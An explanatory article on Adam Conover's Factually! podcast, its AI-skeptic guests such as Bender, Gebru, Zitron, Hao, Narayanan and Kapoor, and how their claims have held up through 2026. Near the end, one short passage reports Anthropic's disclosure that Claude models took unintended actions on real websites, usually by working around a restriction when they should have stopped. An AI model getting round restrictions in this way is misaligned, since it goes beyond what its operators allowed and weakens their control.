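# Adam Conover's Factually! podcast and its AI-skeptic episodes, 2023–2025

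## What is Factually!, and how did AI become one of its regular subjects?

*Factually!* is a weekly interview podcast hosted by the American comedian Adam Conover. It began in 2019 and covers subjects as varied as housing, policing, dark matter, unions and the disappearance of insects. Between 2023 and 2025, at least ten of its interviews were about artificial intelligence. Most of those guests were AI skeptics, meaning people who doubt the industry's claims about what AI can do, what it is worth or where it is heading.

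### From television to podcast

Conover became known through *Adam Ruins Everything*, which ran on the American cable channel truTV from 2015 to 2019 and grew out of a web series Conover made at the comedy site CollegeHumor. An episode usually started with somebody repeating a common belief during an ordinary day. Conover, playing an irritating know-it-all version of himself, then appeared and explained why the belief was wrong, using sketches, guest experts and on-screen citations. In 2017 the show devoted an episode to correcting its own mistakes.

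The podcast had the same purpose but a much simpler format. Conover (2019) announced it as a series of conversations with scientists, journalists and Pulitzer Prize winners, starting on 29 May with the law professor Adam Winkler on the history of the Second Amendment. It began on the Earwolf network, then moved to Starburns Audio in August 2022 and later to Headgum, a comedy podcast network. In 2023 Conover, who by then had a studio with cameras, also began putting the episodes on YouTube.

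A typical episode of Headgum's *Factually! with Adam Conover* is a single conversation of 60 to 90 minutes, often with someone who has just published a book. The podcast feed also carries the audio of short researched monologues that Conover writes for YouTube. AI is a regular subject but far from the main one. From 26 February to 2 July 2025, the feed carried 19 interviews, one every Wednesday, and 11 monologues. Three of the interviews and two of the monologues were about AI, which got much less time than Donald Trump's government.

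The change from sketch show to interview matters for a subject like AI. A television segment could present several sources, but in an interview the guest is more or less the only source, so Conover's choice of guest largely determines what listeners hear. That matters little when experts agree, but on AI they did not. Headgum's description of the 2023 episode *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots with Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru* acknowledged "total disagreement" among those who understand the technology, then offered listeners "what everyone gets wrong about A.I." It is hard to do both, because debunking works best when there is a settled answer.

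### Some terms

Much of the show's AI coverage since 2023 concerns ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which run on large language models. A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. In training, the program receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To write something, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To turn the model into a chatbot that answers questions, companies usually train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

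Few people dispute that account of the mechanism, but they disagree about whether it produces any understanding of the text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper co-written by Bender, a linguist, and Gebru, a computer scientist, popularized "stochastic parrot" as a name for a system that joins likely word sequences without reference to meaning. Others think that predicting text well enough requires a program to pick up something like knowledge of what the text is about. The answer bears on how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Building AGI is the mission of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

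A skeptic can doubt AI's abilities and still be afraid of it, because a bad system does plenty of damage once an employer, an insurer or a police department relies on it. Conover held this view in 2023. People who worry about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future) mostly worry because they expect AI to become very capable, as the AI companies do.

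### "A.I. is B.S."

He set it out in "A.I. is B.S.", a YouTube monologue he released in the spring of 2023. The exact day is uncertain because the post about it on his website, Conover (2023), is undated. It sits between posts from February and July and puts the release "a few weeks back." *Video Brutally Takes Down the AI Hype Wave*, Harrison Dupré's report for the technology site Futurism, gives the monologue's length as 25 minutes.

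Conover began by distinguishing two meanings of "AI". The first is a field of computer science that researchers have worked on for decades, and he granted that it had made major strides. He criticized the second, a marketing term that companies attach to products that barely work in order to raise their share price. He argued that a technology company can't get by on being profitable. It has to persuade investors that it owns something disruptive enough to dominate a whole industry, and in 2023 AI was the obvious thing to claim.

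He then attacked the fear of superintelligent machines, calling it "a tech bro fantasy, designed to distract you from the real risk." For Conover, the real risk was that companies would lie about what their products could do, take real people's work to build them, and get people to accept worse versions of services they already had. In one of his jokes, an insurance company's AI billing department refuses to pay for a session with the health plan's AI therapist.

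His examples included Tesla's Autopilot and Microsoft's Bing Chat. GeekTyrant's *Adam Conover Talks About Problems with A.I. in New Video* mentions two more: technology ethicists at Google and Microsoft who lost their jobs after raising problems, and Tesla's dishonesty about AI in its videos. The latter probably refers to the 2016 self-driving demonstration that a Tesla engineer later testified was staged. Conover also conceded that AI has some useful applications, including collision detection in cars and video game characters that adapt to the player.

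The essay makes several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. The claim about investors is the best supported, because it describes an incentive and gives cases of companies acting on it. But companies have the same reason to oversell a product whether or not it works. Tesla's video is good evidence that Tesla misled people, but it is very little evidence about what language models can do. On that question, Conover relied on the idea that ChatGPT is a glorified autocorrect, which even Harrison Dupré, who loved Conover's video, called a sweeping conclusion that not everyone would share.

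The word "designed" is weaker still, since it implies that somebody spread the fear of superintelligence on purpose, as a distraction. Companies may well profit from that fear, but people with nothing to sell were writing about the danger years before there was a chatbot market, so profit can't be the whole explanation.

### The writers' strike

Conover had a more immediate reason to care about AI in 2023. He had been on the board of the Writers Guild of America West, a union of film and television writers, since 2021, and that year he sat on the committee that negotiated its contract with the studios. The talks failed, and the writers went on strike from 2 May to 27 September. The episode with Bender and Gebru came out six days before the strike began.

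The guild published its AI proposal as the talks broke down. Under the proposal, AI could not write or rewrite "literary material," AI output could not count as "source material," and the studios could not train AI on writers' work covered by the contract. By the guild's account, the studios rejected all of this and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

The two phrases in quotation marks determine who gets paid. Literary material is the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar writing, which earn a writer money and credit. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts. A writer who adapts something generally has a weaker claim to credit and rights than one who starts from nothing. If a studio could count a chatbot's poor first draft as either kind of material, it could hire a writer to fix the draft, pay the lower rate for a rewrite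 and dispute the writer's claim to have created the story.

The contract that ended the strike ruled that out. Under the contract, AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, and AI output does not count as source material. A studio must tell a writer if material it provides came from AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but no company can require them to. The guild did not get its ban on using writers' scripts to train AI, and only reserved the right to argue that doing so breaks the contract or the law. That October, Conover called the writers' and actors' strikes "unbelievably successful" on his website.

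None of these terms depends on AI being good at writing. The scheme with the poor first draft works better for the studio if the draft is cheap, and its quality hardly matters. So Conover could call AI worthless in one setting and bargain hard over it in another without contradicting himself. He knew in detail how employers might use the technology against writers, and he had a stake in the argument because his trade's pay depended on stopping them.

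### The AI episodes

Headgum's *Factually! with Adam Conover* was already covering AI before the strike. Its older listings include a December 2019 episode in which Sarah T. Roberts, who studies social media moderators, discussed the "oversold fantasy of artificial intelligence" and the human labor behind it. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had organized workers there, talked about myths around AI in December 2020. In June 2021, the engineer Missy Cummings explained why self-driving cars were not coming soon.

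Bender first appeared on the show in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. In its summary of *The Real Problem with A.I. with Emily Bender* (2022), Earwolf urged listeners to "resist the urge to be impressed" by big technology companies' promises. A week later, a computer scientist discussed the flaws of cryptocurrency, and in early 2023 Dan Olson, who makes the YouTube channel Folding Ideas, came on to critique the technology hype cycle. So by the time chatbots became a popular topic, the show already had a way of covering heavily promoted technology, and it covered AI the same way. The approach doesn't fit AI perfectly, because ordinary people found everyday uses for ChatGPT much faster than they did for blockchains.

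Later episodes covered other aspects of AI. Headgum's *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I. with Gary Marcus*, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, discussed short-term risks, such as scams and misinformation, and longer-term ones. The journalist Karen Hao came on for Headgum's *What the Hell Happened at OpenAI with Karen Hao* after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without a public explanation. Headgum's *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting with Ed Zitron*, with the technology critic Ed Zitron, was about money. An AI bubble is investment that far exceeds what AI revenue can repay and that will collapse.

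The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then returned to what the technology can and can't do. In *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, they discussed "AI" that turns out to be low-paid people doing the work, a subject close to the one Roberts had discussed in 2019. In *Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?*, Jason Koebler, a founder of the worker-owned news site 404 Media, talked about slop, which is cheap, mass-produced AI text, images and video.

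The table starts with Bender in 2022. Italics mark an episode's title.

| Date | Episode | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2022 | *The Real Problem with A.I.* | Emily Bender | Whether "AI" is a misleading name |
| 26 April 2023 | *A.I. and Stochastic Parrots* | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru | Common mistakes about AI |
| 12 July 2023 | *The ACTUAL Danger of A.I.* | Gary Marcus | Short- and long-term risks |
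| Late 2023 or early 2024 | *What the Hell Happened at OpenAI* | Karen Hao | OpenAI's history and leadership crisis |
| 3 July 2024 | *The A.I. Bubble is Bursting* | Ed Zitron | AI's costs against its returns |
| 2 October 2024 | *Two Computer Scientists Debunk A.I. Hype* | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Marketing against real ability |
| 26 February 2025 | *The AI Hoax is Destroying America* | Ed Zitron | Technology billionaires in government |
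| 19 March 2025 | *A.I. Companies Are Stealing Your Face* | Kashmir Hill | Facial recognition and privacy |
| 28 May 2025 | *A.I. Companies Believe They're Making God* | Karen Hao | AI as a religion in Silicon Valley |
| 3 June 2025 | *Did Elon Tell Grok to Promote "White Genocide"?* | None (monologue) | Elon Musk's chatbot and a conspiracy theory |
| 30 June 2025 | *AI Is Making You Dumber* | None (monologue) | What AI use does to thinking |
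| Undated | *Will A.I. Slop Replace the Internet?* | Jason Koebler | The business of AI slop |
| 2025 | Interview | Steven Adler | Guest is a former OpenAI safety researcher |
| 31 December 2025 | Interview | Ethan Mollick | Guest is a business professor who studies how people use AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor came back on 18 March 2026 for Headgum's *Debunking AI’s “Existential Risk” with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026). The show's description named no topics in 2025, but a newer version, on Apple's page for Conover, lists "the rise of AI" first and "the fight for workers' rights" second.

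## What did the guests say AI is, and why did most of them reject warnings of extinction?

In June 2022, Emily Bender came on *Factually!* to discuss whether, as Earwolf put it, the real problem with AI was the way people use the term. She returned with Timnit Gebru on 26 April 2023, a month after the signers of an open letter asked AI companies to stop training larger models. Bender and Gebru were billed on the show as having written the stochastic parrots paper, which contains the fullest version of their case.

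### The stochastic parrots argument

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by its training task, predicting text. For example, a program given "She took an umbrella because it was" might assign "raining" a probability of 0.6, "cloudy" 0.1 and "Tuesday" 0.0001 (invented numbers). If the next word is "raining", the program's penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.5. If it is "Tuesday", the penalty is −ln(0.0001), or about 9.2. Training adjusts the program to make its average penalty as small as possible over an enormous amount of text.

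The program receives the word "raining" and the words that tend to appear near it, but has no contact with rain itself. Bender and colleagues conclude that the training data contains only the form of language, the strings of letters, and that a model trained on it has no access to meaning.

Older language models usually predicted each word from the previous five or fewer, so their text soon wandered. Newer ones use far longer passages and can stay on topic for paragraphs. Models also grew, from 340 million adjustable numbers in Google's BERT in 2019 to about 1.6 trillion in its Switch-C in 2021. As an example of fluent output, the paper reproduces a biography of a Russian mercenary leader that OpenAI's GPT-3 produced after being given two short questions with answers and a third question without one.

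People automatically work out what a speaker believes and is trying to say. They do the same with a text whose author they have never met, so they also read meaning into text that has no author. "Stochastic" in the paper's title means involving chance. Gebru explained in an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a parrot speaking in coherent sentences would impress most people, though it is only repeating things.

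The point about readers is a good one, but people would read meaning into the text whether or not there was any, so their impression isn't evidence either way about whether the program understands. As separate evidence that it doesn't, Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which models did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues. In a well-known case from 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, close to the score of untrained people. When they rebalanced the questions so that words like "not" no longer gave away the answer, BERT's score fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

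Most of the paper is about harm. A model trained on text from the internet picks up the prejudices of the people who write most of it, and its output can end up in the training data of the next model. Extremists could use a model to fill a message board with fake supporters. Fluent translations hide mistakes, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. People can also extract private information from models, more easily from larger ones. The environmental damage falls on people who get little from the technology, such as residents of the Maldives, whose language had no comparable model. The paper proposed that developers collect only as much data as they could document.

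None of these harms requires a machine with goals of its own, and most don't depend on the theory of meaning. A biased hiring tool, for example, does the same damage whether or not it understands the applications.

### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper was famous before it came out. Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on 2 December 2020 that the company had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff the draft fell below the company's standard for publication. He said it left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that Google had only a day to review it. He also said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Fortune (2020) reports him saying that the company accepted her resignation.

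Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her vacation, and that Google fired her over a message to colleagues accusing it of paying lip service to diversity. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. The published paper lists one author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru.

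The dispute made it easy to believe that large companies suppress criticism of their products, but it has no bearing on whether language models understand anything. Dean's stated objections were about energy and bias. Gebru went on to found the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

### The octopus

Bender's argument about meaning comes from "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper she wrote with the linguist Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression requires recovering the right intention, which is usually about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system trained only on expressions has not seen the intentions paired with them.

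They illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A describes a coconut catapult and asks for advice on building one, it can reply only with something vague and encouraging. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to use some sticks for defense. The octopus has nothing useful to offer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

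An obvious objection is that the islanders sent too few messages. The internet contains a great deal of advice about bears, and today's chatbots answer the question easily. Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus would then be repeating other people's advice, but that makes the bear question a much weaker test of understanding.

Another objection is that patterns in text may carry information about the world that produced them. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in "Emergent World Representations" (2022) by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave the model no rules and no picture of a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Although a board game is far simpler than the world, the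 result is direct evidence against the broad claim in the parrots paper that text from a language model isn't grounded in "any model of the world."

Bender and Koller also limited their argument to training on form alone, and accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with something else. Many newer systems train on images, or on feedback about whether their code ran or their answer was correct, so the octopus argument doesn't obviously apply to them.

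### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter that divided AI's critics. Its signatories wrote that AI laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control." They asked for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write safety rules that independent auditors could enforce.

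This request was more moderate than many critics suggested. It left existing products and most research alone. The signatories also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and they wanted companies to be liable for harm and to label synthetic media. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

The letter's first reference was the stochastic parrots paper. The letter also cited "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4 led by Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft. Bubeck later moved to OpenAI and argued against Bender in *Parrots vs. Sparks*, the Computer History Museum's public debate on whether chatbots understand.

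Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major answered the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted people to discuss the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace these harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labor.

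That sentence explains much of their hostility to talk of extinction. If the danger is a "powerful digital mind", the company that built it starts to seem less responsible for the harm. Gebru had told The Markup in 2022 that describing models as intelligent lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. This is a reasonable worry about language, but holding a company responsible for its system doesn't make the system safe, just as a chemical plant can explode even though its owner is fully responsible for it.

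Some also suspected the motives behind the letter. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's story about AI benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harm "is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk signed the letter, and the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had also just incorporated a rival AI company, xAI. On the other hand, asking for a stop to training new models would be an odd way to promote the companies that train them.

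The organizers replied the same day in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They assumed AGI was possible because they knew of no natural law against it, but admitted they might be wrong. They called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers deeply concerning, and said no one had to choose between these problems and the larger ones.

Two months later, more than 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. In August, Bender and the sociologist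 Alex Hanna made a similar case in *Scientific American*, citing wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and deepfake pornography as harms AI was already causing.

In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from these things. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which concerned them more anyway. The distraction argument therefore looks wrong about the public, though legislators or funders, whose time and money are limited, could still be distracted.

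### Guests who disagreed

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the pause letter as the start of an identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about its future ones. The show's guests didn't all fit on one side. Gary Marcus, a guest in July 2023, doubted chatbots' reliability as much as Bender did, but he had signed the letter. His interview covered both kinds of risk, and in presenting it, Factually! complained that companies talked about long-term risks while overlooking bias and scams.

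Marcus had explained this combination in a March 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk". Like Conover, he thought a mediocre and unreliable AI could be dangerous if enough people used it and someone connected it to things that matter. I think this is the better position, because it doesn't make safety depend on a theory of meaning.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with Bender in another way. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which they first came on the show to discuss, separates predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to particular people, from generative AI, which produces text and images. They have a low opinion of most predictive AI. In one of their examples, a hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had died less often, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send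 home would have endangered them.

They treat generative AI as a real advance that companies oversell, and they use it themselves. Taking "A.I. Hype" in the title of the first interview to mean that all AI is fake would miss the book's main distinction.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's second appearance was about their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which Headgum presented as an alternative to the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence. They also consider electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

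Narayanan and Kapoor first separate four things that people call AI progress: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations slowly rearrange themselves around them. The last stage took decades with electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little for a factory until its owners redesigned the building and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this stage to be similarly slow for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or insurers demand evidence. They add that counting users exaggerates adoption, because many people use a chatbot for only a small part of their working week.

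Building on this, they argue that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power, because somebody has to give it access to money, machinery or weapons. They expect that companies would normally grant that access gradually, after a system had proved reliable in less important work, and that human jobs would increasingly involve supervising AI. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, the most speculative of the risks they discuss. For misuse, they prefer defenses outside the model, such as better email filters against scams. They also oppose policies that would concentrate AI in a few companies, because that would leave society more fragile if a safeguard failed.

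The best reply I know of is "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", which Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project published in July 2025. The group had earlier written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. They point out that doctors, lawyers and officials started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. More importantly, slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow down an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones. A system could then become very capable before it had gradually earned people's trust.

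Later that year, people from both camps wrote "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that if strong AGI arrived soon, it would not be normal. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when such systems will appear.

### The claims against the evidence of 2026

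In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance," and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. Her claim is very hard to defend after the mathematics of autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which calculations are too hard to approximate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, considered the proof's construction completely new, Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", November 2026). All three proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

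An AI system is unlikely to produce a long, correct proof by luck. If a proof has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof is right about once in 23,000 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because AI systems can make many attempts and discard the failures. But random search through possible proofs would get nowhere, so something in these systems makes good steps much more likely than bad ones, including in arguments that nobody had written down before.

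Bender's defenders can still reasonably reply that performance doesn't settle whether a system understands. Lean checks proofs purely by their form, and hardly anyone believes that Lean understands mathematics. If understanding requires an intention to communicate, or experience of the things that words refer to, no proof could demonstrate it. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a machine that works with form, because a formal proof doesn't have to refer to anything in the physical world.

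This reply gives up what made the octopus argument useful. The argument predicted that a system without understanding would fail at something. If such a system can still solve problems that defeated experts for decades, then we can't use its lack of understanding to predict what it will be unable to do, or to reassure ourselves about extinction.

Evidence of misbehavior bears more directly on risk, though it doesn't show whether AI understands anything. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal. These incidents are far from extinction, but they count against the assumption that keeping AI under control will be routine.

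Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual change has a mixed record. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but not the general upheaval that faster forecasts might suggest. That fits the prediction fairly well. Progress inside the AI laboratories fits it less well. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Alexander and the AI Futures Project had described AI-assisted research as a way around slow adoption.

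Bender's public position had changed little by the middle of 2026. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she said that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money." In her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she objected to comparing people with computers and urged scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited labor. She made these remarks before the autumn's proofs, and "unsubstantiated" is now the wrong word for many of the claims about the models' abilities. Her complaints about labor and the environment don't depend on what the models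 can prove.

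## What did the show say about AI companies and their money, and has it held up?

Karen Hao came on *Factually!* to discuss OpenAI on 10 January 2024, seven weeks after Sam Altman got his job back at the company. Hao had profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020 and also written the magazine's article on the stochastic parrots paper. According to Headgum's summary, the interview covered OpenAI's trouble with being a nonprofit and a future for AI "at the mercy of the capitalist forces that drive it."

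### A nonprofit that needed billions

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that no shareholder could press it to put profit ahead of safety. But training larger models cost far more than donors would give. In 2019, the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and reportedly another $10 billion in 2023.

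The nonprofit's board still controlled OpenAI and had no duty to its investors. On 17 November 2023 it fired Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so they would have lost a lot of money if it collapsed. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

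The need for capital explains Altman's return well but his firing much less well, because the directors' complaint was about honesty. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Money did shape the company's later restructuring. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a more ordinary for-profit company, in which the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors.

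### *Empire of AI*

Hao returned on 28 May 2025, eight days after publishing *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI that draws on about 300 interviews, including interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. She compares AI companies to colonial empires because they take other people's data and land, rely on cheap labor abroad, and justify this by claiming a civilizing mission. She grants that they aren't openly violent, as the empires were.

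The evidence on labor is strong. In Kenya, workers for the contractor Sama read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. *Time* reported in 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Hao interviewed some of these workers and described what the job did to their families and mental health.

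The evidence on water was weaker. Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. In November 2025, the blogger Andy Masley calculated that the real figure was about a fifth of what the residents used. Most of the gap came from a mix-up between liters and cubic meters, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Hao acknowledged and corrected the error. It invalidates the book's most striking environmental figure but doesn't affect the Kenyan interviews.

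The second episode was titled *A.I. Companies Believe They're Making God*. Hao had good material for the comparison to religion. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI at a company retreat. In 2013, Altman quoted a saying on his blog that "the most successful people create religions."

These stories fit poorly with Conover's suggestion in 2023 that the fear of superintelligence was "designed" to distract the public, because people who burn effigies in private probably believe what they are saying. Their fervor doesn't make them wrong. A prediction about what machines will be able to do can be checked, unlike most religious claims, and AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 partly bore this one out.

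### "The A.I. Bubble is Bursting"

Ed Zitron, the guest on 3 July 2024, was more interested in whether anyone would ever pay for AI than in what AI executives believed. He writes a newsletter on the technology industry and runs a small public relations firm, according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Factually! announced the interview by complaining that ChatGPT was burning "obscene amounts of cash daily with little return," that Google's AI was giving useless and sometimes dangerous advice, and that technology companies would soon run out of new training data.

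The announcement also mentioned the "Rot Economy," Zitron's name for a system in which investors reward growth above everything else. In his account, a company that already has most of its possible customers can't grow much by improving its product, so it squeezes those customers or announces an enormous new market. He introduced the idea in a 2023 essay and returned to it in *The Rot-Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2024), a month before the interview. On this view, the largest companies turned to AI when they ran out of other ideas.

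Dan Luu tested one version of this claim in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and described Google and Microsoft as desperate for growth. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also grew strongly.

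Luu, who used to work at Google, does confirm part of the theory. A search engineer there told him in 2013 that the company would gradually make advertisements look more like search results, because each small change earned more money, and that is what happened. But these changes made Google richer while making its search worse. If the rot economy works as Zitron describes, there is no reason to expect the companies in it to fail soon.

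### What OpenAI earns and loses

In mid-2024, outsiders knew little about OpenAI's finances. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT cost about $700,000 a day to run. In June 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $3.4 billion a year. Three weeks after the *Factually!* episode, the publication estimated that OpenAI could lose $5 billion in 2024. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), Zitron told his interviewer, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the estimate had shocked him.

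He later obtained much better numbers. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The table shows them beside figures for the third quarter of 2026. The revenue for that quarter comes from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the loss comes from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

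| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

The show was right that OpenAI was burning through a lot of cash. The company's operating loss in 2024 was about $24 million a day, far more than the old estimate of what ChatGPT cost to run. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

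The claim of "little return" has proved wrong about revenue and use, but it still holds for profit. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), up from about 200 million two years earlier, and it now takes in more revenue in a quarter than it would have in two years at its 2024 rate. It is losing less per dollar of revenue, but even if it triples its revenue in 2027, as it forecasts, it would still burn nearly as much cash.

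The "8X" in Zitron's headline is misleading. It compares net losses of $5.1 billion and $38.5 billion, and the larger number reflects a $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' stakes, which isn't money OpenAI spent. The operating loss grew about 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

The accounts also cast doubt on Zitron's claim to Bateman seven months earlier that OpenAI spent two or three times its revenue on inference, the computing needed to answer users. OpenAI's entire "cost of revenue" for 2025 was $7.5 billion, compared with revenue of $13.1 billion. Zitron could still be right if OpenAI records a lot of its inference spending as research, but he would need to show that it does.

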